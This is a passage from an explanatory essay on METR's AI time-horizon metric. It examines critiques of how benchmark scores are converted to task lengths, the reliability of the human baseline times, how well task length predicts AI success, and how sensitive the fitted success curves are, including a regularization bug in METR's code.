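A co-author of the METR paper also ran the check and worked out why it was so noisy. Only 32 of the 170 tasks remained, which widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. Cutting the period to a third of its length also triples the error in the growth rate, for a total factor of 6.9. When the co-author included the SWAA tasks, the doubling time was roughly eight months, close to the original seven.

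When the author left out both SWAA and RE-Bench, METR's program would not run because some of the random redraws produced a trend in which time horizons fell over time. After the author overrode the error, the 2024–2025 trend gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to mid-2047 for the date when AIs reach a one-month time horizon. The author called this consistent with the main result but "pretty uninformative". Among the private tasks shorter than one hour, it was hard to tell whether longer tasks were any more difficult for AIs, and the author warned that the time horizon might not work as a measure with so few tasks.

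## The case that the trend restates rising benchmark scores

An ordinary benchmark score is the share of tasks an AI solves. METR converts the same passes and fails into a length of time, and some critics think this conversion creates the exponential trend. shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that once METR assumes a logistic success curve, an AI that solves one more task is "almost guaranteed" to continue the straight line on the logarithmic chart. If so, the chart would mostly show that benchmark scores have risen.

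shash42 tested this by ignoring most of METR's data. The test used each AI's overall accuracy on HCAST, the distribution of task lengths, and a slope parameter of 0.7 for every AI. It used no information about which tasks an AI had solved. The time horizons still followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. shash42, who is not a statistician, was unsure how much this mattered.

The reconstruction works because a curve with a fixed slope parameter only has to match the AI's total number of successes, so for a given total, it doesn't matter which tasks the AI solved. An AI that failed the short tasks and solved the long ones would get the same time horizon as an AI that solved the short tasks and failed the long ones, if both solved the same number.

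METR's published estimates allow each AI its own slope, so an AI's time horizon depends somewhat on which tasks it passes, as well as on its total score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay that Gregory Lewis wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed. Its score would rise, but its time horizon would fall by about 25%, because the curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Such cases are exceptions, and Lewis finds that the total score predicts the time horizon very well.

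### How steady scores become exponential time horizons

An idealised task suite shows how the conversion works. Suppose its tasks take people between one second and about 18 hours, a range of 16 doublings, with equally many tasks in each doubling. Suppose also that an AI solves every task shorter than its time horizon and fails every longer one. If s is its score as a fraction and h is its time horizon in seconds, then

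s = log₂(h)/16, so h = 2^(16s)

Each additional 6.25 percentage points, or one sixteenth of the tasks, doubles the time horizon:

| Score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 56.25% | 8 minutes 32 seconds |
| 75% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 81.25% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 87.5% | 4 hours 33 minutes |

If the best score rises by 6.25 points every seven months, or 10.7 points a year, the time horizon doubles every seven months, so linear growth in the score produces exponential growth in the time horizon.

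The sharp cutoff is unrealistic, but it makes little difference in the middle of the suite. A commenter on shash42's post explained that a logistic curve is symmetric around its 50% point, so the shorter tasks that an AI fails roughly cancel out the longer ones that it solves. Near the top of the suite, too few longer tasks remain to offset the failures, so the sharp cutoff makes the score too high. With a slope parameter of 0.7, an AI with a time horizon of 1 hour 8 minutes would score 73% instead of 75%, and one with a horizon of 4 hours 33 minutes would score 83% instead of 87.5%.

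METR's real suite behaves much like this one. Lewis estimates that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six points of score. But METR's tasks are less evenly spread; only 14 of the original 170 take between one and four hours, so a simple count gives about four points per doubling in that range instead of 6.25, though METR's weights would change that figure. Lewis also finds a bend at a score of about 25%, where AIs have solved most of the seconds-long SWAA tasks and are starting to solve HCAST tasks. Below the bend, each point of score adds slightly more to the logarithm of the time horizon.

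### What could have broken the trend

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to shash42 that the logistic curve did not cause the exponential trend. The employee had replaced the curve with a straight line relating success to the logarithm of task length. Some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge, but the trend was still exponential. The employee attributed the trend to the suite's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, scores rising at a roughly steady rate, and AIs consistently doing worse on longer tasks.

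METR's choice of task lengths affects how fast the scores rise, but converting the scores to time horizons removes this effect. Suppose METR had instead spaced its tasks evenly in minutes, from zero to 16 hours, and that each AI could do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. An AI with a limit of one hour would score 6.25%, and AIs with limits of two, four and eight hours would score 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The scores would now grow exponentially, while the time horizons would be the same as on the original suite. This is a good reason to reject the claim that the conversion creates the exponential.

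Scores also did not have to rise steadily. If the time horizon had grown by one hour each year, from one hour to two, three and four, the score on the idealised suite would have risen by 6.25 points in the first year, 3.7 in the second and 2.6 in the third. METR's method would then have shown the time horizon growing in a straight line on an ordinary scale and flattening on a logarithmic one. If scores had stopped rising, the time horizon would have stopped growing too.

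shash42 moved towards this view in the comments, writing that the logistic fit now seemed not to matter. shash42 then asked what would have broken the trend, and guessed that it would take months in which AIs stayed at about the same accuracy. Another commenter pointed out that whether one more solved task continues the trend depends on when an AI solves it.

shash42 also noted that METR mostly adds AIs that it expects to push the frontier. This keeps weaker AIs off the chart, but it could not have hidden a long stall, because the next record would have arrived late and fallen below the line.

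The accuracy-only reconstruction cannot show whether AIs find longer tasks harder. If an AI solved a random half of the idealised suite, a fixed slope would give it a time horizon of 4 minutes 16 seconds, the same as an AI that solved every task up to that length and none longer. METR also fits the slope, which would make the random AI's curve nearly flat and show that task length does not predict its success. The justification for describing an AI's ability as a length of time therefore comes from the results on individual tasks, even though they add little to the estimate.

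On some benchmarks, longer tasks are no harder for AIs. In its note on the limits of the time horizon measure, METR cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and an AI's success rate. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, did not know why.

### Whether a scale can show the size of an improvement

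Lewis accepts that the good fit between time horizons and scores is an empirical finding, but objects to treating the exponential as showing how fast ability grows. In a comment on shash42's post, Lewis compared the scores of three AIs on METR's suite (66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5). The time horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The same results look like ability taking off when charted as time horizons, but a sceptic looking at a chart of the scores could say that a year of dramatically rising investment had added another 10%.

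Choosing between the two charts would require an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. A student who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. The test can rank the students, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are in ability.

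Lewis considers whether Elo ratings could solve the problem. In chess, a given difference in Elo rating always predicts the same odds of winning. The same idea works on a test if each question counts as an opponent. A student who gets six out of ten has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets four out of ten has odds of 2 to 3, so the first student's odds are 2.25 times as high. Lewis accepts this as a real scale for answering test questions, but not for ability at maths. Even in chess, few people would conclude that the best programs are infinitely better than humans, although the programs never lose to them.

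The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses similar mathematics. It is a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method so that people could compare AIs that had not taken the same tests. It fits the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates AIs. This has the same form as METR's success curve, except that the fit infers the difficulty from the scores. If α is 1, an AI that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below.

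Those distances come from the logistic function, and Lewis points out that other functions fit about as well. When Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained almost as much of the variation in scores. Lewis thinks the choice of function makes little difference to the overall trend. A bigger worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate current AIs. If AI progress slowed but new benchmarks separated AIs more finely, the index might keep rising at the same rate. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by assuming, as the formula does, that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

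Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI chart is therefore a fairly straight line, while the chart of time horizons in hours curves steeply upwards. Lewis nevertheless calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

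Lewis also argues that treating time horizons as amounts of ability has strange consequences. METR's revised TH1.1 estimates are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute increase between these neighbouring versions would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this is an extreme case, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its confidence interval is very wide, and its 80% horizon was only about 40% longer than Opus 4.5's. But the same problem arises with any exponential trend. If the time horizon doubles every six months, the gain over the last seven months is always larger than all the progress before it.

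This is a strong argument against saying that an AI with twice the time horizon is twice as capable, but it does not affect the claim that the time horizon has doubled, which is about task length.

### What human time adds to a score

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from human task times, which may grow exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability. If so, steady gains in AI ability would produce exponential gains in time horizon. For example, Lewis would need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a maths PhD student could answer quickly, but the student is not thousands of times better at maths. Psychologists find that response times vary roughly on a logarithmic scale, which fits this idea. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its baseliners on tasks from its codebase.

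Someone who had helped build METR's suite gave a similar explanation in reply to Lewis's earlier comment. A complex task often consists of several simpler ones, as getting groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task contains several tasks from the level of complexity below, the time humans need grows exponentially with complexity. The commenter used this to defend measuring tasks on a logarithmic scale, but it also fits Lewis's view that ability may be growing steadily.

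The same person did not expect an AI with twice the time horizon to feel twice as good. A user would step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because the AI would have written more code and failed in more complicated ways. The person guessed that doubling the time horizon might speed up work on long tasks by about 1.2 times. Lewis makes a related point about METR's studies of software engineers. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, the measured effect of AI on engineers' speed went from roughly 20% slower to 20% faster, though the later figure has many caveats.

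Measuring tasks by human time gives the results a meaning outside the suite. A score of 75% depends on the mix of tasks, and removing the SWAA tasks would lower it without making the AI any worse. A time horizon gives a testable prediction about new tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian call this link to an external scale the chart's key idea, and note that educational researchers had already done something similar with reading ability.

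The prediction is useful only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time is a good predictor on METR's software tasks, but other researchers have found a weak relationship on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant work. Even on METR's tasks, the time scale may contribute less than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian do not convert their ability scores to time, yet after rescaling the scores almost match METR's time horizons.

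### Agreement with other benchmarks

Time horizons also track general benchmark indices closely. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports that Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score, the ECI. For AIs held out of the fit, the ECI accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The ECI only uses benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, which excludes time horizons, so the prediction isn't circular.

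This agreement gives some support both to defenders of METR's measure and to critics who consider it redundant. It suggests that the rise in time horizons is not limited to METR's tasks. But if a cheap index already predicts most of an AI's time horizon, METR's result adds less information about which AIs are more capable.

The correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that such figures are higher when the models' release dates are spread widely. It gave the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

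Index scores predict time horizons less well when the AIs being compared are closer together. Donahue's data include GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which all have a time horizon of four minutes, although their index scores are 85, 109 and 112. Among recent AIs, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 174 and Opus 4.6 scores 177, but their time horizons are 5.8 and 12 hours.

Predictions made in December 2025 were also in the wrong order. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch used the ECI to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5. METR's TH1.1 estimates are 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours, so Gemini 3 Pro has the shortest time horizon of the three rather than the longest. Noise could partly explain this, because the predictions for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fall within METR's confidence intervals and the one for Opus 4.5 is only just outside.

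Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, differed even more. Donahue fitted a line to 14 recent AIs and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. The index accounted for 97.7% of the variation. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling choices, used Anthropic's internal version of the index and predicted 40.3 hours. That version accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The two predictions differed by a factor of 2.5 even though both fits were almost perfect, and METR's suite had too few tasks of these lengths to show which prediction was more accurate.

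The indices match METR's trend more closely on growth over several years than on the exact rate. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. METR's TH1.1 trend for AIs from 2024 onwards is faster, with a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months.

Lewis also questions whether the indices independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, and called this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Lewis thinks both accelerations could come from a change in the tests. Developers began to release reasoning AIs in 2024, just as many new benchmarks focused on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate AIs about 1.5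 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar change where the SWAA tasks give way to HCAST. Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive", because the index could still measure progress correctly even if the new benchmarks separate AIs more sharply.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found a speed-up in the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Lewis's explanation fits this exception, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates AIs less sharply. Epoch instead suggests that WeirdML showed no speed-up because it gives AIs only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch might also have missed a speed-up in WeirdML, because it had only about a year of results from before the reasoning AIs.

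## The case that human time is a poor measure of difficulty

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AIs. Some critics doubt that METR's human times are accurate, and others doubt that even accurate times would track how hard a task is for an AI.

The LessWrong essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* raises the second doubt in its most general form. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The essay asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three-fifths as hard. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that people take longer to multiply longer numbers by hand, but a calculator gets every answer right until the result has too many digits for its display.

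METR's results page rules out the easiest counterexamples by limiting long tasks to coherent pieces of work that people could not trivially split up and do in parallel. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. A commenter on the essay added that the link between human time and difficulty doesn't need a theory behind it, because METR presents it as an observed regularity. The essay's author agreed that a measure can predict well without reflecting anything fundamental, but thought the evidence for this one was weak.

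### Whose time METR measured

Nathan Witkin's January 2026 essay, *Against the METR graph*, makes the harshest criticism of the human times. For the full HCAST collection, 140 people, recruited mainly through METR employees' professional contacts, made 563 attempts. The 2025 suite used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task by Witkin's calculation. Witkin argues that three people from METR's own network cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

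Witkin also objects to how METR paid the people it timed. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded people for increasing the time METR wanted to measure, and that anyone unlikely to be the fastest had a financial reason to slow down.

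This incentive is weaker if people can move on to another task. For example, at a rate of $80 an hour and an average time of two hours, someone who succeeds in two hours earns $240, or $120 an hour, while someone who takes three hours earns $320, or about $107 an hour. The slower worker gains only if there is no other work to move on to. Hourly pay may well have lengthened some attempts, but nobody has measured by how much.

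Witkin has better evidence that the baseliners were slow because the work was unfamiliar. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's own engineers were five to 18 times as fast as outside baseliners on problems from METR's codebase. Witkin argues that a task METR lists at five hours might take an engineer with the right expertise one hour, so the time horizon would overstate how well an AI could replace that engineer.

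METR concedes that its human times "likely overestimate" how long an expert would take, but says that it is comparing AIs with skilled newcomers and gives both equally little context. On the problems from METR's codebase, the AIs' results matched their time horizons only when METR used the outsiders' times. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have concluded from this that it was using the wrong yardstick, because most software development involves people who know the code. But a time horizon can be correct for a new contractor and several times too long for an experienced maintainer, and readers may mistake the contractor's figure for the maintainer's.

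Errors of this kind would not change the growth rate if they inflated every human time by the same factor. Witkin doubts that they do. Experts would probably save more time on long tasks than on short ones, because even an expert needs some minimum time for a short task. Correcting the times would then narrow the range of task lengths and make the doubling time longer.

This is plausible, but the recordings suggest an effect in the opposite direction. If half of a ten-minute task is spent on instructions, the work itself takes five minutes. Subtracting five minutes from an eight-hour task barely changes its length. This correction would therefore increase the ratio between long and short task times and shorten the doubling time. METR would need experts' times across the whole range of tasks to determine which effect is larger.

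In the comments on Transformer, the news site that ran the essay, a reader argued that the graph clearly contained some information and asked Witkin for specific predictions. Witkin replied that the graph should not change anyone's views, except by showing that AIs are improving at software engineering, which nobody disputes. Witkin also rejected other benchmarks as support, because many of their human times are annotators' guesses.

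Witkin's measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. Even an 18-fold overestimate is a little over four doublings, and the time horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the overestimate applied in full to Opus 4.6 and not at all to GPT-2, the doubling time over those seven years would be about eight months instead of six.

### Tasks that nobody completed

METR averages only the successful attempts, which creates a bias in the other direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. Suppose one task takes people from one to ten hours and another takes from one to 100. The two would get about the same human time, because METR would see only the attempts that finished early.

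Thomas Kwa of METR says that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would have made the human times longer. Kwa adds that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher than the geometric means METR used. Both choices made the tasks look shorter, while Witkin's criticisms imply that the tasks look too long.

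METR had to estimate the human time for tasks that nobody completed, including the HCAST contributor's own task. METR based this estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusted the tester but was uneasy about the incentive. METR's dataset also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

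The contributor then removed all the estimated tasks, repeated METR's analysis, and was surprised that the forecast hardly changed. AI was still forecast to reach a one-month time horizon before 2030. This may be because METR had adjusted its estimates well, or because most of the estimated tasks were so hard that the AIs always failed them. If an AI with a one-hour time horizon fails a task, it makes little difference whether METR lists the task at ten hours or 18.

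The second explanation is not reassuring about newer AIs, because they complete many of the long tasks. The contributor warned in 2025 that the estimates might matter more for the next year's AIs, and TH1.1 still relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks.

### How well length predicts success in METR's data

Even perfect human times would be of little use if they did not predict which tasks AIs can do. Kwa and colleagues had reported that human time accounted for 83% of the variation in AIs' average success rates (an R-squared of 0.83). shash42 thought that the good fit came from the seconds-long SWAA tasks, and expected an almost vertical line and a very low R-squared without them.

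A commenter ran the regression again without the SWAA tasks:

| Tasks included | Change in average success rate per doubling of human time | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.072 | 0.83 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | −0.076 | 0.51 |
| HCAST only | −0.077 | 0.48 |

The slope is almost the same with or without the SWAA tasks. Either way, each doubling of human time lowers the average success rate by seven to eight percentage points. The commenter suggested that shash42 had misjudged the chart because many of the points for long, failed tasks overlap, which makes them look less numerous than they are. shash42 accepted the correction but pointed out that 0.51 is still much lower than 0.83.

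R-squared can fall even if the underlying relation stays the same, because it depends on the range of task lengths. For a straight line,

R² = β²V / (β²V + s²)

where β is the slope, V is the variance of the logarithm of task length, and s² is the variance of the success rates around the line. If the tasks become more alike in length, V falls and so does R². One of METR's authors gave the extreme case of a suite in which every task takes 47 minutes. AIs would still do better on some tasks than others, but length could explain none of the difference, so R² would be zero. The author said that METR had built SWAA partly to widen the range. If longer tasks were not really harder for AIs, adding the short ones would have lowered R² instead of raising it.

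A rough calculation shows how much of the drop the narrower range explains. Suppose the full suite spreads its tasks evenly over 16 doublings of length, and the suite without SWAA covers only ten of them. If the slope and the scatter stay the same, R² falls from 0.83 to about 0.66. The remaining drop to 0.51 requires more scatter among the longer tasks, with a typical deviation from the line of about 21 percentage points instead of 15. METR's tasks are not spread this evenly, so these figures are approximate. Still, the narrower range probably explains much of the drop but not all of it, and length does seem to be a less accurate guide to difficulty for tasks longer than a minute.

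The slope within HCAST alone is almost the same as the overall slope, which is good evidence that the line does more than connect an easy group of tasks (SWAA) to a hard group of a different kind (HCAST). The relation is not equally strong everywhere, though, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time.

Length explains only about half of the variation between the longer tasks (an R-squared of about 0.5). Another factor is what METR calls messiness, a set of 16 features that make a task more like real work. METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and Witkin notes that no AI in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Human time is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a single task, though it is a reasonable guide to the average difficulty of many.

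### Other kinds of work

The link also holds for some problems outside METR's suite. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming. Their data included 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times after each problem's publication. AIs succeeded less often on problems that had taken those people longer. For a typical configuration, a simple exponential decay in success with human time accounted for 92% of the variation between groups of problems.

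That 92% is not comparable with METR's 51%, because averaging problems into groups removes much of the scatter between individual problems. But human time also predicted how many tokens (the units of text an AI generates) the AIs needed. Among problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, it used about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer on those that took people ten times as long.

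In other domains, human time is a weaker guide. Nguyen and Fithian give the example of video understanding, where the likely reason is that a person has to watch a long video to answer even an easy question about it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that errors may be large for benchmarks whose published results are too coarse to show how success changes with task length. The lack of any link between price and success on SWE-Lancer is harder to interpret, since a job's price is only a stand-in for human time.

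Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the link between human time and difficulty across most of the US labour market. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of tasks in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that an AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote self-contained examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. For every example, five of 41 AIs wrote an answer of up to 700 words.

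Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a person. They also rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The final data contain 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks.

The AIs' answers reached this standard 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data. If the success rate started at 60%, a tenfold increase would lower it to 53% in this study and 34% in METR's data. In half of the 22 occupation groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero.

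Mertens and colleagues found that METR's very short tasks did not cause the gap, since removing the shortest ones changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. The researchers think it more likely that the tasks differ, because METR's have definite right answers and their own are open-ended.

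Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the flat slope. Computer and mathematical occupations are the closest to METR's tasks, and their slope was −0.29, almost as flat as the overall figure. The format of the test may matter more. An AI that receives all the necessary information in 150 words does not have to find it, use software or recover from its own mistakes, and these demands may be what make a day-long job harder than an hour-long one. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out work with files, software and other people. Their result is strong evidence against applying METR's success curve to all office work, but weaker evidence against the curve for software agents.

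A flat curve also makes the doubling time misleading. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AIs could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds much faster than METR's trend. Yet success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. On such a flat curve, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, so a two-point gain is enough to double the time horizon. If the log-odds of success had improved at the same rate on a curve as steep as the one fitted to METR's data, the doubling time would have been about 11 months. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

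### People also fail at longer tasks

Some critics think METR's method understates progress because it holds AIs to a standard that people don't meet. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the short SWAA tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the success curve that METR fitted to its baseliners' results to work out how people would score on METR's measure. The baseliners' 50% time horizon was 98 minutes, and their predicted success rate on a 16-hour task was 22%. GPT-5 had already passed them, with a time horizon of 137 minutes.

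The post proposes comparing AIs with people at each task length. The human-relative horizon is the length at which an AI's success curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 was more reliable than the human baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, but its success rate fell faster with length, so the baseliners were more reliable on longer tasks.

In the notation of METR's success curve, the crossing point t\* is

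log t\* = (b log h − b′ log h′) / (b − b′)

where h and b are the AI's time horizon and slope parameter, and h′ and b′ are the same quantities for people. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizon over the same period. The formula suggests why it grew so quickly. AIs' slope parameters had been drifting towards the human value, though the trend was noisy. As the two slopes become similar, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves rapidly towards infinity. The 1.9-month figure therefore combines longer time horizons with small changes in the shape of the success curve.

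The human-relative horizon, the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one, is very sensitive to the slope of the model's curve. It was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released shortly afterward. The slope, measured as the fall in log-odds of success per doubling of task length, was 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. With a slope of 0.45 and the same 50% time horizon, Opus 4.5 would have had a human-relative horizon of roughly 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks. At 444 billion minutes, which is far longer than any task METR tested, both curves predict a success rate of about one in 200,000.

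The post warns against taking the figure literally but interprets it as showing that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's baseliners. The human curve is a weak standard, however, because METR was trying to time successful attempts, not to measure how often people succeed. The curve also counts baseliners who gave up on a task to try another as unable to do the first one.

The author also tried a stronger human baseline, which assumes that people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reversed the order of the two AIs. The author concluded that accurately forecasting when AIs will match people on long tasks requires better human baselines.

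## How much the results depend on the fitted success curve

A small change in slope can move the human-relative horizon by years. METR's 50% time horizon is far less sensitive to the slope, but it also depends on the shape of the curve. METR chose a logistic curve before fitting it to any data.

The choice of curve does not create the exponential trend, but it can make the estimate for a particular AI too high or too low. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, measured this effect for METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices by fitting the TH1.1 results in eleven other ways. Most of these fits gave recent AIs shorter 50% horizons, and many gave longer 80% horizons.

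### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen a time horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than an AI's time horizon. With a time horizon of nine hours and a slope parameter of 1, the predicted odds of success on a one-minute task are 540 to one. AIs fail such tasks more often than the curve predicts. METR's fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few of these failures can flatten the whole curve.

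Barry demonstrated the problem using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, left its other results alone and refitted the curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

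These horizons imply a slope parameter of about 0.6 for the real results and about 1 for the altered ones. The two curves then give roughly these chances of success:

| Human time of task | Curve for real results | Curve for altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 82% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 27% |

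The altered results raise the predicted success rates for tasks of up to about six hours and lower them for longer tasks. The 50% point is among the longer tasks, so it moves to a shorter task length.

The real results favour the flatter curve because the steep curve is penalised more heavily when the AI fails a short task. A failure on a one-minute task adds a penalty of 6.3 under the steep curve and 4.0 under the flatter one, while a success adds 0.002 and 0.019 respectively. The steep curve therefore fits one-minute tasks better only if the AI fails fewer than about one attempt in 135, but Opus 4.6 failed about one in 50 on tasks of up to four minutes.

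The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot flatten for short tasks while staying steep for long ones. A few failures on very short tasks therefore raise the predicted chance of success on a day-long task from 27% to 40%.

Results on very long tasks would normally prevent this. If METR had many 50-hour tasks and Opus 4.6 failed nearly all of them, a flat curve would fit those failures very poorly. But TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve. Weaker AIs fail many of METR's existing long tasks, and their 50% horizons hardly fell when Barry made the same change to their data.

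Barry's demonstration means that a quarter of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on failures at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Most of those failures were probably on HCAST tasks that take people a few minutes, because METR found that leaving out the seconds-long SWAA tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%. The demonstration is not evidence that the model's true time horizon is nine hours, since Barry invented some of the successes.

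### The regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also flattened the curves by mistake. It was meant to choose the h and b that made the observed results most probable. Instead, it maximised

C × (sum over tasks of w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]) − b²

with C set to 10. The last term is a regularization penalty, which makes steep curves costly. A slope parameter of 1 costs 1, and one of 0.6 costs 0.36. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero, the value at which task length would make no difference to success, and Barry saw no good reason for doing that.

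The penalty lengthened the time horizons of strong AIs and shortened those of weak ones. It applied only to the slope, so the curve still had to match each AI's overall success rate. For a strong AI, most tasks are shorter than its time horizon, and a flatter curve predicts too few successes on them, so the curve has to move towards longer tasks to compensate. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than its time horizon, and a flatter curve predicts too many successes on them, so the curve has to move towards shorter tasks.

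In the idealised suite of 16 doublings, from one second to about 18 hours, an AI with a slope parameter of 0.7 might have a time horizon of 4 hours 33 minutes. If the slope falls to 0.6 and the total score stays the same, its time horizon rises to about 5 hours 35 minutes. Under the same conditions, a weak AI's time horizon falls from four seconds to 3.3 seconds, and a time horizon in the exact middle of the suite, at 4 minutes 16 seconds, does not change.

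This is why METR's correction mainly changed the 50% horizons of recent AIs, by up to 20%. The error had also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all AIs, especially the earlier ones. METR kept the penalty in its code for convenience, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

### Other ways to fit the results

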